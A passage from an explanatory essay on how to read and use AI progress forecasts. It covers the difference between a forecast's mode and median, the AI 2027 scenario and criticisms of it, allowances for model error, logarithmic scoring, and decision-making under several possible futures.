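The Superhuman AI Researcher comes closest to unaided innovation, though only in one field. A company without human researchers would need AI to choose the experiments and judge the results, even if managers still set the overall goal. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows progress much, and Christiano's figure has a similar condition.

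### The most likely year and the median year

Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for the year in which AI first makes an original contribution unaided:

| Year | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 5% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median is the end of 2030, which means there is an even chance that it will have happened by then. The forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still be 80 percent sure that it won't happen that year.

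The mode also depends on how the forecaster divides the future into outcomes. If "later or never" counts as one outcome, it is the most likely. The median doesn't change when someone merges or splits the later years, so it is usually the better number to quote. But quoting either number alone leaves out this forecaster's one-in-five chance for next year.

People confused the most likely year with the median year when they discussed the best-known AI forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because it "would be annoying to change." In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027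 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

In early 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed its prediction back by years. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that the newspapers had compared the mode of the old forecast, its single most likely year, with newer figures of a different kind. Some had also mistaken a projection that used Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

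The newer projection showed the model's result with every input set to its median, so it was not the median of the model's results either. The two can differ. For example, suppose AI has to overcome two independent obstacles, each with a median time of three years. Setting both to their medians gives three years. But the chance that AI has overcome both by then is 25 percent, so the median time to overcome both is longer.

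Both forecasters have changed their minds a great deal. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, cut his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Revisions in both directions are a good sign, since a forecaster who knew which way the next revision would go should already have made it. The size of these revisions suggests that a range of only two or three years would be too narrow.

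### Why a detailed story is less likely than its outline

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

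In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus calls the scenario a "house of improbable longshots". As an illustration, he supposes that it needs eight independent events, each with a 5 percent chance. The probability of all eight happening would be 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion.

This calculation gives such a low probability mainly because it assumes that the events are independent. AI that had automated AI research would make several of the later steps much more likely. If the first step has a 5 percent chance and each of the other seven has an 80 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of about 1 percent. That is still low, but more than 200 million times Marcus's figure.

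The calculation also covers only one route to the outcome. AI might come to innovate unaided through self-improvement, training on expert judgments of research, or some method nobody has tried. If these routes had 10, 8 and 7 percent chances of being the first to succeed, the outcome would have a 25 percent chance even though each route was unlikely. Marcus partly allows for this by saying that a missed step would delay the timeline, though he adds that some of the events might never happen.

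Marcus's criticism of the presentation is stronger. He objects that *AI 2027* gave no probabilities for its steps or for alternative scenarios, and a vivid story can seem more probable than a dry one with fewer details. The same caution applies to a detailed story in which progress stops in 2028 because chips, data and investors all run out.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepts that detail makes a scenario less likely but says it also makes the scenario more useful, because readers can point to the step they reject. The team also learned from writing the story, when they tried a hopeful ending in which the world took a long time to make AI safe and could not find political events that would make it realistic. They also had to choose goals for the AI in the story, and picked a set that Lifland recalls giving only about a 10 or 20 percent chance.

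Lifland also explains why a good scenario should include some unlikely events. Suppose each month has a 3 percent chance of an extraordinary event. A writer who always chose the most likely next step would describe two years without one, yet the chance of at least one in 24 months is 52 percent (1 − 0.97²⁴). The most likely sequence of events is therefore atypical. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises.

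The outline of the AI 2027 scenario has held up well. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. They were grading their own work, but the scenario contained enough numbers for others to check. Its exact story was always going to be wrong, but readers still learned more about 2026 from it than from most vaguer forecasts.

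### How sure to be that something won't happen

A forecaster may have a model that gives an event a very low probability, but the model itself could be wrong. The overall probability should allow for that:

probability = trust in the model × model's probability + (1 − trust) × probability if the model is wrong

Suppose a model gives an event a 1 percent chance, the forecaster is 90 percent sure the model is sound, and the event would have a 30 percent chance if it isn't. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039, or 3.9 percent. Of that, 3 percentage points come from the possibility that the model is unsound.

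| Trust in the model | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 3.9% |
| 70% | 9.7% |

Suppose a model gives a zero percent chance that AI will innovate without human experts by a given date. A forecaster who has 90 percent trust in the model, and who would put the chance at 30 percent if the model is wrong, should still say 3 percent. The same reasoning applies to someone who is nearly certain that AI will innovate unaided by that date. The 30 percent is the hardest number to choose because it has to come from outside the model, perhaps from other forecasters or from how often similar predictions have failed.

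Lifland made this kind of adjustment in April 2025. Two versions of the team's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because the model might be missing something.

A year later, doubting the model would have helped in the other direction. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. METR's study of Anthropic then led the group to estimate a speedup that large. Someone who had been 90 percent confident in the model, and would have given such a speedup a 30 percent chance if the model was wrong, should now be about 55 percent confident in it.

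Forecasters can also discourage false certainty by using logarithmic scoring. The penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Probability given to the event | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Infinite | 0 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.11 |

Saying 10 percent instead of 1 percent raises a forecaster's penalty by 0.1 each time the event fails to happen and lowers it by 2.3 each time it does. The higher forecast is better if such events happen more than about 4 percent of the time. Exaggerating a risk doesn't help, because on average forecasters get the lowest penalty by stating the probability they believe.

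Recent history gives some idea of how often "unlikely" advances happen. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium problems was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by December 2027, which carries a penalty of 2.7 under logarithmic scoring. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

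Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Many forecasters doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that one mistake made many predictions wrong, so the errors are less independent than they look. But forecasters were mostly right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and moving every AI forecast earlier would have made those predictions less accurate.

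### Planning for a future that probably won't happen

Deciding what to believe is separate from deciding what to prepare for. Suppose a science ministry is considering whether to build a team that can check large amounts of AI research. If AI advances slowly, existing reviewers will cope. If it advances quickly, false results could spread through medicine and engineering before anyone catches them. The team would cost 5 units and halve the damage.

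| Future | Probability | Loss without the team | Loss with the team, including its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 0 | 5 |
| Middling | 30% | 10 | 10 |
| Fast | 10% | 100 | 55 |
| Expected total | | 13 | 11.5 |

Building the team lowers the expected total from 13 to 11.5, so it is worth the money. But in the most likely future the ministry spends 5 on the team and gets nothing for it, so a ministry that planned only for that future would never build it. In the middling future, the team only breaks even.

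The team pays for itself when half the expected loss is more than 5. If the middling future stays at 30 percent, it contributes 3 to the expected loss, so the fast future has to contribute more than 7, which it does when its probability is above 7 percent. The ministry therefore only has to judge whether the probability is above that threshold, and doesn't need an exact forecast. Erdil's 20 percent and Kokotajlo's 50 percent would lead to the same decision.

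Between 5 and 10 percent, however, the decision depends on the forecast. The estimate of the damage matters as much. If the fast future caused a loss of 50 instead of 100, the expected loss would be 8 without the team and 9 with it, so the ministry should not fund the team.

### Using several scenarios

Governments often plan with a set of scenarios instead of probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, describes five futures in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off:

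- **Slow Burn** and **Open Frontier**: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks.
- **Augmented Growth** and **Transformation Economy**: AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks.
- **Take-Off**: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Officials ask how a policy would do in each scenario. The scenarios leave out any response by the UK government, so that officials can see what their own policy would change.

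The two middle scenarios are especially relevant to whether experts stay in research. AI is about equally capable in both, but people remain involved in most tasks in one and drop out of most in the other. A plan based only on capability forecasts would miss this difference.

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios because it considers them outside the report's scope. Omitting them stops officials from preparing only for the scenario ranked most likely, and people can agree on a set of scenarios more easily than on their probabilities. But the ministry can't learn from the report whether the probability of Take-Off is above or below 7 percent. Officials might treat all five scenarios as equally likely, or concentrate on whichever suits their existing plans. Scenarios are good for finding out how a policy could fail, but the ministry still needs rough probabilities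 to decide how much to spend on preventing that failure.

Scenarios also go out of date. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts five scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many lead it. In its Plateau scenario, a shortage of data and investment nearly halts progress by late 2026. It is now late 2026, and progress has not stalled. A plateau could still come later, but planners would need a new account of how it begins. The British government likewise replaced its first set of scenarios, from 2023, because AI had changed so much.

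### When a probability is too small to plan around

If a 10 percent chance can justify a hedge, a one-in-a-million chance may seem to justify one too when the loss is large enough. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 million adds 100 to the expected total, far more than everything in the ministry's table. If the ministry accepted this reasoning, anyone could control its budget by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging.

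Nobody can estimate such a small probability well. If the true chance were one in 100 million, the expected loss would be 1 instead of 100, and no evidence could show which is right. There are also tiny chances of disaster on the other side. Reviewers might, for example, delay a treatment that would have stopped an epidemic. A planner who counts only the remote disasters that support their preferred policy will conclude that it is the best one.

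Allowing for model error isn't a reason to take these cases seriously. The earlier calculation gave 3.9 percent because the event had a 30 percent chance if the model was wrong, and we have no reason to assign a chance that high to a disaster somebody has just made up.

Measured trends point toward fast progress in AI research, AI companies are trying to bring it about, and even a doubter like Erdil gives it a sizable chance. A modest hedge would often make sense even if the estimated probability were off by a factor of two. For much less likely futures, it is usually better to fund measures that would also help in likelier ones. The reviewing team might be one such measure, since someone will have to check AI research even if progress is only moderate.

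### Whether predictions crowd out choices

Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, thinks forecasts like *AI 2027* do harm even when they are careful. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Huang argues that a polished story by people with strong forecasting records makes the future seem inevitable and tells readers what will happen to them without showing what they could do about it. Huang also thinks predictions can be self-fulfilling, as when excitement about a technology attracts the investment that lets it win. Marcus similarly complains that frightening stories about AI help companies raise money and speed up the race.

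Something like this could happen in research. If students believe that AI will soon replace mathematicians, fewer will train as mathematicians. Universities might then rely on AI because they have no one else, and the prediction would seem correct whether or not AI was good enough.

According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted it had that much influence. He added that policy recommendations would come later and would make more sense once people understood where events were heading. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated the team's influence and should have published the recommendations with the forecast. The team has since released *AI 2040: Plan A*, and in November it called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

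Huang's objection is a good reason to change how people forecast, but a weak reason to stop forecasting. The ministry could not have decided whether to build its team without some idea of how likely each future was. But it treated those probabilities as fixed, and some decisions can change them. Suppose spending 5 on international agreements would cut the chance of the fast future from 10 to 3 percent and make the slow one more likely. The expected total would fall to 11, slightly less than with the reviewing team. The ministry would miss that option if it only asked which future was coming.

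Forecasters can give one probability for what happens if companies carry on as they are and another for what happens if governments or companies act. Lifland and colleagues give the first kind when they assume no deliberate slowdown. Publishing both would show readers how much difference acting could make. It would also make the forecasts fairer to score, because a forecast shouldn't count as a mistake if people changed course in response to it.
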